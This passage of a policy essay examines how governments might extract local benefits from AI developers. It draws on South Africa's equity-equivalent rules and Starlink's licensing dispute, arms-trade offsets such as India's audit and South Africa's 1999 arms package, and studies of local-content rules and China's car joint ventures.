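The Independent Communications Authority of South Africa (ICASA), the regulator, confirmed in June 2026 that satellite internet operators will generally need a network licence, a service licence and approval to use radio spectrum, according to Moyo (2026), in *ICASA notice sheds light on Starlink’s path into SA*. A poor empowerment score could therefore keep Starlink out of the market entirely, because it cannot sell its service without the licences.

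Under the Electronic Communications Act, ICASA must require that historically disadvantaged groups own at least 30% of a licensee, "or such other conditions or higher percentage" as it sets by regulation. Parliament amended the clause in 2014, and the bill's memorandum described the ownership rule as kept "for the time being" until empowerment requirements could replace it. ICASA's 2021 regulations recognised equity equivalents, but it removed that recognition in 2022. According to TechCentral, SpaceX says it does not sell equity in any country where it has a licence, so it cannot meet the 30% rule.

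Malatsi published a draft policy direction in May 2025. It would have ICASA recognise equity equivalents, but newcomers would still have to make substantial empowerment commitments, according to the South African Government's *Minister Solly Malatsi publishes policy direction on equity equivalent investment programmes*. The department received about 15,000 substantive comments and counted 90% of them in favour. On 12 December 2025 Malatsi issued the final version, the *Policy Direction to the Independent Communications Authority of South Africa* (2025), which told ICASA to "urgently consider" aligning its regulations with the technology sector's code but left the decision to the regulator.

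Malatsi makes two legal arguments. First, the empowerment act obliges every state body to apply the sector code when it sets licence criteria, and the code recognises equity equivalents. Second, the phrase "such other conditions" already allows ICASA to accept something other than shares. He also argues that South Africa needs foreign investment to extend broadband. At a space conference in August 2026 he said the country should let operators serve people now instead of waiting a decade to build its own satellite capacity (Mawson, 2026, *Malatsi backs LEO operators as ICASA calls the shots*). He denies that the policy is meant for Starlink alone, and a presidential spokesperson said four or five other companies had shown interest.

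The chair of Parliament's communications committee, Khusela Sangoni Diko, demanded that the minister withdraw the direction the day after its publication. She said that only Parliament could change the ownership rule. She argued that IBM and Microsoft can use equity equivalents because they do not hold network licences, whereas spectrum is a scarce national resource and local ownership keeps its value in the country (Parliament of South Africa, 2025). She later said that an exemption would be unfair to local operators that had followed the rules, and pointed to companies such as Paratus and Liquid Intelligent Technologies that already offer satellite services through compliant partnerships (Parliament of South Africa, 2026).

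ICASA replied to the minister on 13 May 2026. It accepted that it must apply the sector code when setting licence criteria, but said that full alignment with the code, including equity equivalents, would need an amendment to the communications act.

The wording gives Malatsi's reading some support, since "such other conditions" would add little if 30% ownership were always compulsory. But it permits other conditions without requiring them. Malatsi bases that requirement on the empowerment act, and a court may have to decide which act prevails.

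The communications department told Parliament in a written answer that Starlink had not applied by June 2026 for any of the licences or for the transfer of an existing one (Mzekandaba, 2026, *No Starlink licence application in SA yet*). Later that month ICASA said it could not issue new network licences for now and suggested that operators buy existing ones (McLeod, 2026, *Icasa's blunt message to Starlink and other satellite operators*). In August SpaceX used a hearing about spectrum fees to press ICASA on the ownership rules (van Rooyen, 2026, *SpaceX breaks cover at Icasa satellite spectrum hearings*). Changes to communications law and regulations were under way by October, but Schutters (2026) concluded in *Starlink still no closer to SA market access* that neither would make Starlink's entry easier.

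In *Court bid could open the door to Starlink in South Africa*, McLeod (2026) reported that Sakeliga, a business group, had asked the high court in November to set aside ICASA's decision and let the regulator accept equity equivalents. Two days later, McLeod reported that a telecoms lawyer who supports the 30% rule thought the case had put ICASA in a difficult position. ICASA said on 19 November that it would oppose the case (TechCentral).

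South Africa has so far received neither shares nor equity-equivalent investment from Starlink. According to Mzekandaba, the company has pledged at least $29 million to connect 5,000 schools and $120 million for local infrastructure. Spread over ten years, the school pledge would equal 4% of annual revenue of about $73 million, or about 120,000 subscribers paying $50 a month. Starlink reportedly had around half a million users across Africa at the end of 2025, so the school pledge is not obviously smaller than what the equity-equivalent rules would require.

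Bargaining theory suggests that a fixed law makes a government's threat more believable. South Africa's law has also stopped a minister from accepting an offer he wanted. SpaceX has about 10 million Starlink users worldwide, so it can wait.

### Whether the scheme would reach an AI developer

The communications act would not give South Africa the same leverage over AI developers. An AI assistant reaches its users over other companies' networks, so its developer needs no spectrum or network licence. Parliament would have to create a new licence for AI services before the government could make market entry depend on local ownership or a substitute for it.

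The points system would also put little pressure on consumer apps. People who subscribe to ChatGPT on their phones do not score their suppliers, so OpenAI could ignore the scheme without losing them. Banks, mining companies and the state do care about their suppliers' ratings, and a ministry buying AI could give preference to bidders with an approved programme.

A developer that did want points might get them cheaply. Suppose it sold R1 billion of AI services a year to South Africans but billed them from Ireland, and its only local operation was a sales office worth R20 million. It would owe R6 million once under the 30% measure. If it booked all its sales locally and used the 4% measure, it would owe R40 million every year. The rules count only South African operations, so officials would have to include sales billed from abroad to get the larger sum.

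Resale through cloud companies comes closer to working. Amazon and Microsoft already have businesses and equity-equivalent programmes in South Africa. If a cloud company's local arm sells a developer's model and contributes 4% of its revenue, the country gets a share of the AI sale. But the cloud company pays, not the developer, and a sum fixed in advance would not grow with AI sales. Amazon promised its R365 million in 2019, before chatbots such as ChatGPT existed, and Thulo complained that nobody revisits such sums as a business changes.

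Eligibility could be another obstacle. SERR Synergy (2026), a compliance consultancy, says a multinational's policy against selling shares must predate the 2003 act. If the trade department applied this literally, OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021, could not qualify. The January draft limits the scheme to firms with a "Global Practice", but its own text gives no date. The department could settle this when it finalises the draft.

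A 4% contribution would be only $4 million a year, on the rough estimate that South Africans buy $100 million of AI services a year from a developer with OpenAI's revenue. That is more than the $1.5 million a year such a developer would accept if it expected a twentieth of its other sales to face the same demand. But if the department credited computing power at list price, and providing it cost the developer 40 cents on the dollar, the contribution would cost it $1.6 million, close to what it might accept.

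## Offsets in arms purchases

Governments that buy fighter jets or submarines from foreign companies often demand offsets. An offset applies to a single contract, unlike South Africa's equity-equivalent scheme, which covers a firm's whole local business. To get one, the government can threaten to buy from a competitor. Offsets are therefore the closest older parallel to a ministry buying AI.

### From tender to credit

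The buyer usually states in the tender how much the seller will owe in offsets. Most importing governments ask for 30% to 100% of the contract price, according to Goodman's *Blissfully Blind* (2024), a report for the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International. South Korea asks for at least 50% on contracts worth $10 million to $100 million. India asks for 30% or 50%, depending on the contract's size, according to NewsClick. Goodman counted 47 countries that expect offsets on major US arms sales. Of these, 24 set a fixed percentage and 23, mostly in Europe, negotiate the amount.

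The winning bidder then signs an offset agreement. It normally specifies the offset percentage, the activities that count, the deadline and any penalties, according to definitions from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2011), the US Commerce Department agency that collects offset data. Some agreements require only the seller's "best effort", with no penalty for falling short.

Direct offsets relate to the product being bought. According to *Defense offsets and political leverage* (Spindel 2024), South Korea made engines for the Lynx helicopter and sold them to its British manufacturer, which fitted them to helicopters for South Korea and other customers. Indirect offsets can involve almost anything else. Malaysia obtained PhD places in Britain for its students when it bought British arms, and an Italian defence company agreed to help build a gold and silver refinery in the United Arab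 Emirates.

The seller usually has years to meet its offset obligation. In the 1990s, US firms' agreements gave them slightly more than nine years on average. As the seller completes each activity, it submits a claim, and officials decide whether the activity qualifies and how much credit it earns. If the seller has too little credit at the deadline, the buyer can impose whatever penalty the agreement allows.

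### Meeting a $100 million obligation for less

An offset multiplier is the factor by which the credit a seller receives for an activity exceeds what the seller spent on it. Governments use multipliers to encourage the activities they want most. India's 2012 offset guidelines, for example, credited purchases from small and medium-sized Indian firms at 1.5 times their value, and technology acquired by the state's defence research organisation at up to three times its value. India revised its rates in 2020.

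Suppose a seller owed India $100 million under the 2012 rules, which at 30% would follow from a contract of about $333 million. It could have cleared the debt like this:

| Activity | Value before multiplier | Multiplier | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts bought from small Indian firms | $46.7 million | 1.5 | $70 million |
| Technology for the defence research organisation | $10 million | 3 | $30 million |
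| Total | $56.7 million | | $100 million |

The seller's cost could be far lower than $56.7 million. It needs parts anyway, so buying them in India adds only the difference between the Indian price and what it would have paid elsewhere. If the Indian parts cost 10% more, that is $4.2 million. The technology already exists, so the seller might spend only $1 million on documents and engineers' time to transfer something it values at $10 million. The whole obligation would then cost it about $5 million.

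Other countries have used much larger multipliers. Spindel reports a range from one to twenty, with the highest usually reserved for technology transfer. At a multiplier of five, $20 million of technology would meet a $100 million obligation without any purchases. The average effect is much smaller. In 2011, US firms earned $5.18 billion of credit for activities worth $4.01 billion, a ratio of about 1.3, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Offsets in Defense Trade* (2013). That ratio reflects only the official multipliers. It doesn't account for sellers overvaluing their own technology or counting work they would have placed in the country anyway.

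The buyer may also pay for its own offset, because sellers can add the expected cost to the price of the weapons. A former head of the UAE's offset programme complained in 2007 that sellers hid this cost so well that buyers could not find it. He also said that sellers charged offset fees to countries with no offset policy and used the money to meet obligations elsewhere. Austria's defence ministry alleged that the consortium selling it Eurofighter jets had illegally added 10% to the price to cover offsets. Airbus and its partners denied this, and an Austrian court dismissed the case in 2020.

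### How much sellers have promised

US firms agreed to offsets worth $111.4 billion between 2000 and 2021, an average of 64% of the related contracts' value, according to Commerce Department data that Spindel cites. The average requirement reached 72% in 2021, although new agreements that year came to only $1.41 billion, partly because of the pandemic. By value, about two-thirds of the offset activity US firms reported for 2021 was indirect.

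Goodman thinks the official total is much too low. He applied each country's offset percentage to the sales that the US government had approved under one arms-export programme, and estimated that US firms took on at least $26.1 billion of obligations in the 2021 fiscal year. This is more than 18 times the Commerce Department's figure for calendar 2021. Firms may well be under-reporting, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because Goodman's includes proposed sales that might be signed later or never, while the department counts only signed agreements.

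Later official data are slow to appear. In December 2026, the newest annual report on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Offsets in Defense Trade* page was the twenty-eighth, dated May 2024. Firms still had to submit their 2025 figures by 15 June 2026, according to the Bureau's *Reporting for Calendar Year 2025 on Offsets Agreements* (2026). Governments continue to ask for offsets. Colombia's recent order for two KC-390 transport aircraft from the Brazilian company Embraer included them, according to the trade publication CTO Newsletter (2026).

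### What buyers received

In the best-known assessment, *Arms Trade Offsets and Development*, the economists Brauer and Dunne (2005) reviewed the existing empirical studies and found "virtually no case" in which offsets had brought a country's economy unambiguous net benefits. Arms bought with offsets generally cost more than the same arms bought off the shelf. The deals created few lasting jobs and, with very few exceptions, led to little significant technology transfer, even within the military sector. The review is more than twenty years old, and because the deals were poorly documented, the studies may have missed some gains.

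Later studies of single countries have found somewhat more learning but little growth. *Contribution of Offset to Defence Industrialisation in Indonesia* (Savitri, 2016) draws on documents, a survey and case studies of three state-owned manufacturers between 1988 and 2014. Savitri found that offsets improved workers' skills and brought in technology but seldom led to new jobs, local supply chains, exports or research.

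Indonesia's aircraft maker shows both sides of this result. When the country bought 12 F-16 fighters for $337 million in 1986, it demanded an offset of 35%. The company gained 800,000 hours of work making components and learned to use advanced composite materials, but it abandoned the tools when no further orders came. Years later, the company won contracts to make Airbus A380 parts in open competition, and a former executive said that its offset work had qualified it to bid.

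A later purchase of South Korean training aircraft brought much less. The offset work was worth $2.1 million, under 5% of the contract, and the company hired fewer than ten people to do it. The Korean manufacturer supplied all the parts and took back its special tools when the work ended.

In Malaysia, questionnaires, interviews and official records all indicated that offsets helped firms learn to maintain the equipment the country had bought, and supported some exports and jobs in civil aerospace and electronics. The offsets led to little joint production or research.

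### South Africa's arms package

South Africa's 1999 purchase of ships, submarines, helicopters and fighter jets is the main case that defenders of offsets cite. The contracts were worth R30.3 billion, and the sellers promised R15.3 billion of activity in the defence industry, most of it by 2008. Van Dyk, Haines and Wood (2016) reported in *Development in Adversity* that the sellers had earned R14.2 billion of credit by 2012, or 92% of the promise. A delayed missile contract accounted for most of the shortfall.

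Van Dyk and colleagues argue that this activity saved 59,002 jobs. However, their table gives the figure in person-years, so it is equivalent to about 4,900 jobs lasting all twelve years. Only about 660 of these would be direct jobs. The others are estimated using a model of how spending by suppliers and workers spreads through the economy.

The model also makes the generous assumption that the full R14.2 billion of credit was new production. That sum includes R4 billion of credit for technology transfer and about R10 billion for sales and exports, some of which firms might have made anyway. Actual investment was only about R260 million, less than 2% of the total. The model also doesn't estimate how many jobs the government could have created by spending any offset premium differently.

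The specific achievements are more convincing. Under the programme for Gripen fighters, about 100 employees of the state arms company Denel trained in Sweden. Denel later won a contract to make parts for the Airbus A400M transport aircraft. Van Dyk and colleagues credit the training, but South Africa's own order for eight A400Ms, which it cancelled in 2009, may also have helped.

A separate programme covered investment outside the defence industry. Van Dyk and colleagues call it far less successful, with many abandoned ventures. This is a warning for AI agreements, because most of the benefits countries want from AI developers fall outside the AI industry.

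### India's audit

India's Comptroller and Auditor General, the state's independent auditor, examined 46 offset contracts that the defence ministry had signed between 2005 and March 2018. The sellers had promised a total of Rs 66,427 crore (a crore is ten million), or about $9 billion, according to Janes. The auditor compared what the sellers should have delivered by December 2018 with what they claimed to have delivered and what the ministry had accepted. The dollar figures below use the same exchange rate.

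| Stage | Rs crore | US dollars | Share of amount due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due by December 2018 | 19,223 | $2.6 billion | 100% |
| Claimed by sellers | 11,396 | $1.5 billion | 59% |
| Accepted by the ministry | 5,457 | $0.7 billion | 28% |

The ministry rejected most of the remaining claims because they did not meet the contract terms or procurement rules, according to ThePrint. Some of the rejected work may still have helped Indian firms, so the 28% figure measures compliance rather than benefit. The sellers had until 2024 to deliver the remaining Rs 55,000 crore, which the auditor called a major challenge, according to Business Today's *Defence offset policy performance dismal* (2020).

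Penalties did little to help. India's defence ministry had fined sellers Rs 660 crore (about $89 million) but had collected only Rs 2.97 crore by May 2019, according to Baruah's *In 6 years, just 0.45% fine recovered from foreign vendors* (2020). By the time a government fines a seller, it has often received and paid for most of its weapons and needs the same company for spare parts and repairs, so it has lost much of the leverage it had when choosing between bidders.

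### When offsets work better

Countries with strong industries seem to gain more. Spindel argues that direct offsets can make a buyer an essential part of the seller's supply chain, but only if the buyer's factories can already meet the seller's standards. Britain required offsets in the early 2000s but dropped its formal policy in 2012 because companies such as Boeing and Airbus already had work there that would be expensive to move. South Africa's defence industry had employed about 130,000 people in the mid-1980s, before the 1999 package.

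This pattern is hard to interpret. A skilled workforce may help a country make good use of an offset, but it also attracts foreign companies that have no offset obligation, so some of the work in Britain might have gone there anyway.

Poorer countries usually rely on indirect offsets, and Spindel argues that these can deepen their dependence. A country that already needs a foreign company for its weapons may come to need it for a factory or training programme too. Computing credits that work only on one developer's platform would have the same effect.

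Governments may want offsets for reasons beyond economics. Offsets can make an expensive arms purchase easier to defend, because ministers can point to local jobs and investment. They may also strengthen ties with an ally. An offset that loses money may still serve the government that negotiated it, though taxpayers might prefer a cheaper weapon. A minister could likewise use a training programme to win support for an unpopular AI contract, even if it trained few people.

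### Secrecy and corruption

The public can rarely check any of this. US firms report their offsets to the government, but officials publish only totals combined across companies, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025). Goodman reviewed 14 countries that buy American weapons and found very limited transparency in nearly all of them. Companies want to hide their terms from competitors and future customers. An AI developer would likewise prefer a confidential package to avoid setting a precedent.

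Secrecy also makes offsets useful for corruption. An indirect offset lets an official steer a foreign company's money to a chosen firm or district without putting the payment in the public budget. When Poland negotiated to buy F-16 fighters, the offices of the president and prime minister reportedly promoted favourite projects and sought offsets for their own political districts. Indian investigators have examined at least three cases in which sellers allegedly used offsets to pay bribes. Offset payments to a UAE state fund also reportedly led to about $20 million going to the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank that has promoted closer defence ties with Gulf states.

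These are mostly allegations, and prosecutors dropped a similar case in Portugal. Nobody knows how common corruption is in offset deals. The cases still show why officials should publish who receives the benefits as well as how much the seller has promised.

Even full disclosure would not show how much an offset added, known as its additionality. Researchers would also need to know what the country would have paid without the offset and what the company would have done there anyway. None of the studies above has a comparison group that would show this. Sellers and procurement agencies produce most of the figures, and both have reason to make the results look good. Critics often rely on failed or corrupt deals, which attract the most attention. Savitri notes that earlier evaluations drew mostly on anecdotes from single countries and reached mixed conclusions.

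### How to test for additionality

A government could make the effects of an AI agreement easier to measure by asking bidders for two prices, one with the benefit-sharing commitment and one without. The difference would show how much the government is paying for the benefits. Bidders might set the prices strategically, but a competitor that could provide the benefits cheaply would have reason to undercut them.

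Before announcing its demands, the government could also ask each developer what it already plans to provide in the country, and give credit only for what exceeds those plans. A developer that expected this rule might hide or delay its plans, so the government could check what the developer provides in similar countries that impose no condition. If it already offers free courses to 1,000 people per million inhabitants in those countries, the first 1,000 places per million should earn no credit.

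When more people apply for training than the programme can take, officials could choose participants by lottery and later compare the jobs and earnings of those who won and those who lost. This would show whether the course helped people, but the government also needs separate evidence on whether the developer would have offered it anyway.

Suppose a developer promises 10,000 training places and values them at $500 each, or $5 million in total. Its record elsewhere suggests that it would have offered 6,000 of them anyway. Of the other 4,000 participants, half would otherwise have taken an equally good free course. The condition has then produced 2,000 additional trained people, worth $1 million at the developer's own valuation. If the course is online and each extra student costs the developer $10, the 4,000 extra places cost it $40,000.

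### What this means for AI promises

AI benefits are even easier to overvalue than aircraft parts. A manufacturer must make each part, but a developer can offer an existing online course to another thousand people at almost no cost. The developer also sets the list price of its own computing credits. If officials accepted that price and applied a multiplier of three, a developer could clear a $100 million obligation with credits listed at about $33 million. If the credits cost the developer 40 cents per dollar of list price, it would spend about $13 million, or less if some expired unused.

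A government that wants to avoid this can define the obligation by what people receive. It could require that a certain number of engineers pass an independent exam after a year's training, or that local universities use a fixed amount of computing time. It should avoid multipliers unless it has independently checked an activity's value. Counting only results is harder on the developer, which cannot fully control how many students finish or how much computing time universities need. The developer may therefore ask for lower targets in return.

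A ministry buying AI may be able to change suppliers more easily than an air force that has just bought a fleet of jets, so its leverage could last longer. But an arms seller's obligation is a share of a contract that can be worth billions. Most AI contracts will be much smaller, so the same share would secure less. Many governments have also agreed not to demand offsets outside defence, as Goodman notes, and this may rule out offset clauses in ordinary AI contracts.

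Where such a clause is legal, the timing of payment matters more than the size of the fine. India tried to collect penalties from companies after they had failed to deliver. A ministry that pays for AI services monthly could instead withhold part of each payment until the developer has provided that month's training or computing power.

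## Statistical studies of local-content and technology-transfer rules

The offset studies had no comparison group, but economists have better evidence on two related policies, local-content requirements and China's joint-ownership rule for foreign carmakers. For about four decades, China required these companies to share ownership with a Chinese firm before making and selling cars there.

Australia introduced the first local-content rule in 1948, for car parts. Governments are now using such rules more often. The monitoring service Global Trade Alert counted fewer than 200 new measures between 2008 and 2013 and more than 500 between 2014 and 2020, according to the economists Ing and Grossman in *Local Content Requirements*, a 2024 collection of studies they edited.

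### How a local-content rule acts on prices and suppliers

Suppose a factory builds motorbikes from ten parts that each cost $100 on the world market. Local suppliers can match that price for five of them. Assembly costs $500, so each bike sells for $1,500. The government then requires six local parts, and the cheapest local version of the sixth costs $200. Each bike now costs $100 more to make, so the factory raises its price to $1,600.

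| | Bikes sold | Local parts per bike | Total spent on local parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 100,000 | $500 | $50 million |
| After the rule, if sales fall by 10% | 90,000 | $700 | $63 million |
| After the rule, if sales fall by 35% | 65,000 | $700 | $45.5 million |

The rule makes the factory buy more local parts for each bike but sell fewer bikes. Local suppliers are worse off if sales fall below about 71,400 bikes, which is more likely when customers can easily switch to imports. Any gain to suppliers comes at someone else's expense. In the middle row, suppliers sell another $13 million of parts, and buyers spend an extra $9 million.

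Grossman (1981), in *The Theory of Domestic Content Protection and Content Preference*, showed that a local-content rule has the same effect as a mix of more familiar trade policies and can produce the opposite of what the government wanted. A tariff on finished motorbikes would raise demand for everything a local factory uses, while a local-content rule by itself only raises the factory's costs.

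Firms may also be able to pay a tariff instead of complying. Under the North American trade agreement that replaced NAFTA, a car can cross the region's borders duty-free only if 75% of its value comes from the region, up from 62.5%. A carmaker that finds this too expensive can buy parts anywhere and pay the ordinary US tariff, which was 2.5% when Head, Mayer and Melitz studied the change for Ing and Grossman. Using data on where each model's engine and transmission came from, they simulated the effect on employment in parts factories. Employment would have risen by about 20% if every carmaker had complied, but the predicted rise was only 2.3% because some would choose the tariff. When refusing is cheap, a stricter rule can bring a country less than a mild one. At the 85% threshold that the United States first wanted, the simulation predicted a fall in parts employment.

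### India's solar auctions

Between 2014 and 2017, India's central government auctioned contracts to build solar plants. In some auctions the winners had to use cells and panels made in India. Others had no such rule, and firms could bid in both, which made the auctions something close to an experiment. *The short-term costs of local content requirements in the Indian solar auctions* (Probst et al., 2020) compares 277 bids from 85 firms.

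Some firms, such as Indian companies that made their own panels, were more likely to enter the restricted auctions. Probst and colleagues therefore estimated each firm's likelihood of entering from characteristics such as its size, ownership and experience, and adjusted for this when they compared prices. They found that the rule raised the price of electricity by about 6%. Panels accounted for 42% of the cost of a solar plant, so if the panels caused the whole difference, Indian ones cost about 14% more than imports.

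The government covered the extra cost, which was $55 million to $70 million in present value for 0.8 gigawatts of capacity. Developers built 97% of the projects under both kinds of auction, so the rule did not prevent plants from being built.

The effect on factories is less certain. India's annual panel production grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2014 to 0.8 in 2018. Probst and colleagues find this hard to explain without the rule, since Indian panels could not compete on price. But imports grew from 1.3 gigawatts to 9.3, so Indian firms' share of the market fell from about 13% to 8%. Their exports did not grow. Indian and imported panels both fell quickly in price, and the 14% gap between them stayed the same. If the rule had been making Indian firms competitive, the gap should eventually have narrowed, though four years may be too short to see this.

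The evidence on skill is weaker still. Indian inventors filed more solar patents after 2014, but the number was already rising. *The impact of local content requirements on domestic innovation* (Scheifele and Münch) matched firms that had bid in restricted auctions with similar firms that had not. Solar patents rose by 8 in the first group and by 15 in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant.

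The rule may still have affected innovation, because the study could reliably detect only an increase of at least 1.38 patents per firm. Scheifele and Münch thought the restricted auctions had probably created too little demand to pay for that much research. They also suggested that the rule was too lenient, because the restricted auctions had looser quality standards and fewer bidders.

India dropped the rule after the United States complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its solar industry has since grown a great deal, and the trade publication PV Tech describes a move "from fragmented assembly to integrated industrial manufacturing". The auctions may have helped prepare for this, but India has also supported manufacturers in other ways, and no study here separates the effects of the auctions from those of the other support.

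### Other countries and other industries

Scheifele, Bräuning and Probst (2022), in *The Impact of Local Content Requirements on the Development of Export Competitiveness*, tracked exports of solar and wind equipment from 124 countries between 1995 and 2017. They compared each of the 17 countries that had introduced local-content rules with a weighted mix of countries without such rules. Most of the 17 did no better than their comparison. China and Spain were the exceptions, and both became large exporters of wind equipment.

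The countries that broke into these markets already exported related products before they introduced the rules. Electronics makers, for example, could move into solar panels. Most of the other governments chose products too different from what their firms already knew how to make.

Local-content rules can bring in local factories more easily than they can create exporters. *The effects of local content requirements in auction schemes for renewable energy* (2020) reviewed research on South Africa, Brazil, India and China. It concluded that most researchers thought the rules had helped to bring component factories to these countries, though the effect varied by country and technology. The review attributed the differences to the size and stability of the market, the design of the policy, the strictness of the rule and the country's existing industry. It also criticised the research as lacking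 rigour, so its favourable conclusion is weaker evidence than the comparisons in India.

Ing and Grossman's collection covers other industries, and most of its results are unfavourable. Flaig and Stone started with 565 measures and chose seven that were likely to distort trade and could be modelled, including Brazil's local-content rule for 4G networks and South Africa's for mining. They predicted that these measures would have small and generally negative effects on the economies using them. However, their model assumes full employment, so a job created in one industry must come from another, and it doesn't allow for firms improving with practice. It can therefore measure a rule's economic costs much better than any long-term benefits.

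Several chapters examine Indonesia, which later blocked sales of Apple's iPhone 16 under a local-content rule. Vadila and Christian compared trade in about 740 products covered by such rules between 2004 and 2020 with trade in products that were not covered. Exports of the covered products grew more slowly in the five years after a rule took effect, and imports did not fall significantly. The rules may have made Indonesian manufacturers less competitive, but officials may also have picked industries that were already in trouble.

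Ing and Zhang simulated a 2013 Indonesian rule that penalised suppliers to the oil and gas industry for using too few local inputs. Complying raised affected firms' unit costs by 24% on average, and the firms that depended most on imports were the least likely to comply. Firms that complied used more local inputs, but this made local inputs more expensive for other firms, which switched to imports. Ing and Zhang estimated that the rule reduced national output by 0.2% and employment by 0.1%, and raised consumer prices by 0.4%.

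Some mining rules resemble AI agreements in requiring foreign companies to train local people. Korinek and De Sa found that mandatory targets for buying local inputs had done little for local suppliers, often because officials had set targets that no local firm could meet. They also pointed out that meeting the targets reduced mining companies' profits, and therefore the taxes and royalties they paid.

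### China's exchange of market access for technology

The strongest evidence for requiring foreign firms to share their knowledge comes from China. When the country opened to foreign investment in 1978, it made about 2,600 passenger vehicles a year. Import tariffs of around 250% gave carmakers that wanted Chinese customers a strong reason to build locally. American Motors formed the first joint venture with a Chinese partner in 1983, and Volkswagen followed a year later.

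China's early car ventures mostly assembled kits of imported parts and taught their Chinese partners little. In 1994 the government banned kit assembly, required research centres and the use of local parts, and limited foreign ownership to 50%. It kept that limit until 2022. WTO rules forbid countries from openly demanding technology in return for market access, so after joining in 2001 China relied mainly on the ownership limit.

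Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2025), in *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading*, examined whether the Chinese partners learned anything that other Chinese carmakers did not. They used surveys in which the marketing firm J.D. Power asked buyers of nearly every car model made in China about faults and performance. The table gives the number of faults per 100 new cars.

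| Type of maker | 2001–2003 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint ventures | 276 | 95 |
| Chinese firms with a foreign partner | 485 | 123 |
| Chinese firms without a foreign partner | 348 | 133 |

Firms with a foreign partner improved the most, but they also started from the worst position and were all state-owned, so comparing them directly with other firms would be unreliable. Bai and colleagues instead compared the strengths of particular cars. BMW's joint venture with the Chinese firm Brilliance made cars with good engines, while Toyota's venture with FAW, another Chinese carmaker, made cars with better interiors. If the Chinese firms were learning from their partners, Brilliance's own cars should have had relatively good engines and FAW's relatively good interiors, whatever their overall quality.

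When a joint venture's car scored one standard deviation higher on some aspect of quality, its Chinese partner's own cars of the same type scored 0.098 standard deviations higher on that aspect than other Chinese firms' cars. Bai and colleagues estimated the effect on quality by multiplying 0.098 by the gap in faults between the partners' cars and the joint ventures' cars. The partners' cars had 498 faults per 100 cars in 2001, and the joint ventures' cars averaged 179 over the whole period, so the gap of 319 gives about 31 fewer faults. The partners' faults fell by 375 per 100 cars by 2014, so the joint ventures explain 8.3% of the improvement.

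The requirement helped, but most of the improvement came from other sources. In Bai and colleagues' 2023 draft, which used a different period and a wider range of estimates, the higher quality raised the partners' sales by only 0.9% to 3.9%.

The knowledge seems to have spread mostly through workers who changed jobs. Bai and colleagues' 2024 working version used the career histories of about 53,000 people on LinkedIn and data on parts suppliers. It attributed 34% of the learning to workers who moved from the joint venture to its Chinese partner, and 14% to shared suppliers. The 2023 draft put these shares as high as 54% and 65%, so the exact numbers deserve little confidence. Workers and suppliers also did not move at random, so the figures do not prove causation. Patents played almost no part, as only 27 of the industry's 10,626 patent transfers and licences came from a joint venture.

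Learning was clear only in partnerships more than ten years old, and those formed after 2000 showed none by 2014. It grew with the number of cars the joint venture had made, but not with the number the Chinese partner had made on its own. Bai and colleagues think the partners learned mainly by watching the foreign firm's production process. Sharing a factory does not guarantee such learning. General Motors ran a plant in the United States with Toyota from 1984 to 2010 but largely failed to spread Toyota's methods to its other American plants.

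*International Joint Ventures and Internal Technology Transfer vs. External Technology Spillovers* (Jiang, Keller and colleagues, 2018) matched records of all of China's international joint ventures from 1998 to 2007 with data on firms' productivity and patents. Foreign investors tended to choose large, productive and innovative partners, which would probably have done well in any case. After allowing for this, Jiang and colleagues found that partners became more productive and filed more patents once the venture began. Other firms in the same industry and suppliers to the joint ventures also gained.

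These gains do not show that requiring joint ventures worked better than letting foreign firms choose them. When China joined the WTO, it dropped the requirement for many activities. Joint ventures fell from 63% of foreign investment in 1997 to 21% in 2012, yet their benefits to other firms in the same industry increased. Jiang and colleagues think that foreign firms shared more once they trusted the rules. It may also be that the ventures formed after the change were the ones both sides wanted, and that these were the most productive.

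Joint ventures may still have given China something that foreign-owned factories would not have. *The Spillover Effects of International Joint Ventures in China*, a US National Bureau of Economic Research summary of this work, reports that joint ventures benefited Chinese firms more than wholly foreign-owned firms did. The productivity gains were roughly twice as large when the foreign partner was American, probably because American firms were closer to the technological frontier.

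ITIF (2024), a Washington think tank, summarised a model in which China's stock of technology would be about 36% smaller, and its GDP about 6.4% smaller, without the production and knowledge that spread from multinationals. These estimates cover every firm with a foreign investor, including those that would have come to China without any conditions, so they are far larger than the effect of the joint-venture rule.

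### What the comparisons leave out

Bai and colleagues measured only the advantage that partners had over other Chinese carmakers, so they left out anything the whole industry learned from the foreign firms, which could be substantial. Of the workers who left a joint venture for a Chinese carmaker, only 27% joined that venture's own partner. The others took their experience to different firms, which may help explain why carmakers without a foreign partner had nearly caught up by 2014. The 8.3% figure is much too low if the requirement attracted foreign carmakers that would otherwise have stayed out of China, but it may be too high if they would have come anyway and brought better technology to factories they fully owned.

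There is no way to observe how China would have developed without the requirement. India's solar auctions allow a better comparison, because restricted and open auctions ran side by side. But they covered only a few years in one industry, which was long enough to measure a higher price but too short to see whether firms became competitive. Partnerships in the Chinese car industry took more than ten years to show clear results, so a study that ends after four years will usually find the costs of a policy and miss most of its benefits.

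Governments also choose which industries to protect. If they choose promising ones, a study may count growth that would have happened anyway as an effect of the rule. If they choose industries with strong lobbies and weak prospects, the rule will look worse than it is. Matching firms or countries on their past records reduces these biases, but it cannot account for information that officials had and researchers lack.

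Success also attracts more research. China's car industry became the largest in the world, and there are detailed records of its products, suppliers and workers. A country whose joint ventures closed after a few years would offer researchers little to study. Jiang and colleagues note that India, Mexico, Turkey, Nigeria and Malaysia also had joint-venture requirements, but that evidence on their effects was limited and often came from small samples. One assessment of India's requirements was based on two Japanese motorcycle companies. The results from China are therefore probably better than a typical country could expect.

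### Which lessons carry over to AI

A model that a developer runs on servers abroad has almost no parts that a local factory might make, whereas a car has thousands. The nearest equivalents to local content are local data centres, the developer's local staff, and text and speech in the country's languages.

A data centre is the closest equivalent to a factory, but a percentage rule suits it badly. If chips and other imported equipment make up 60% of the cost, no developer could meet a 50% local-content requirement, but a developer could probably meet a 30% requirement with the land, construction and electrical work it would have bought locally anyway. A government would get more by naming specific work that local firms can nearly do already, such as maintaining the cooling equipment. The renewable-energy exporters similarly built on related industries.

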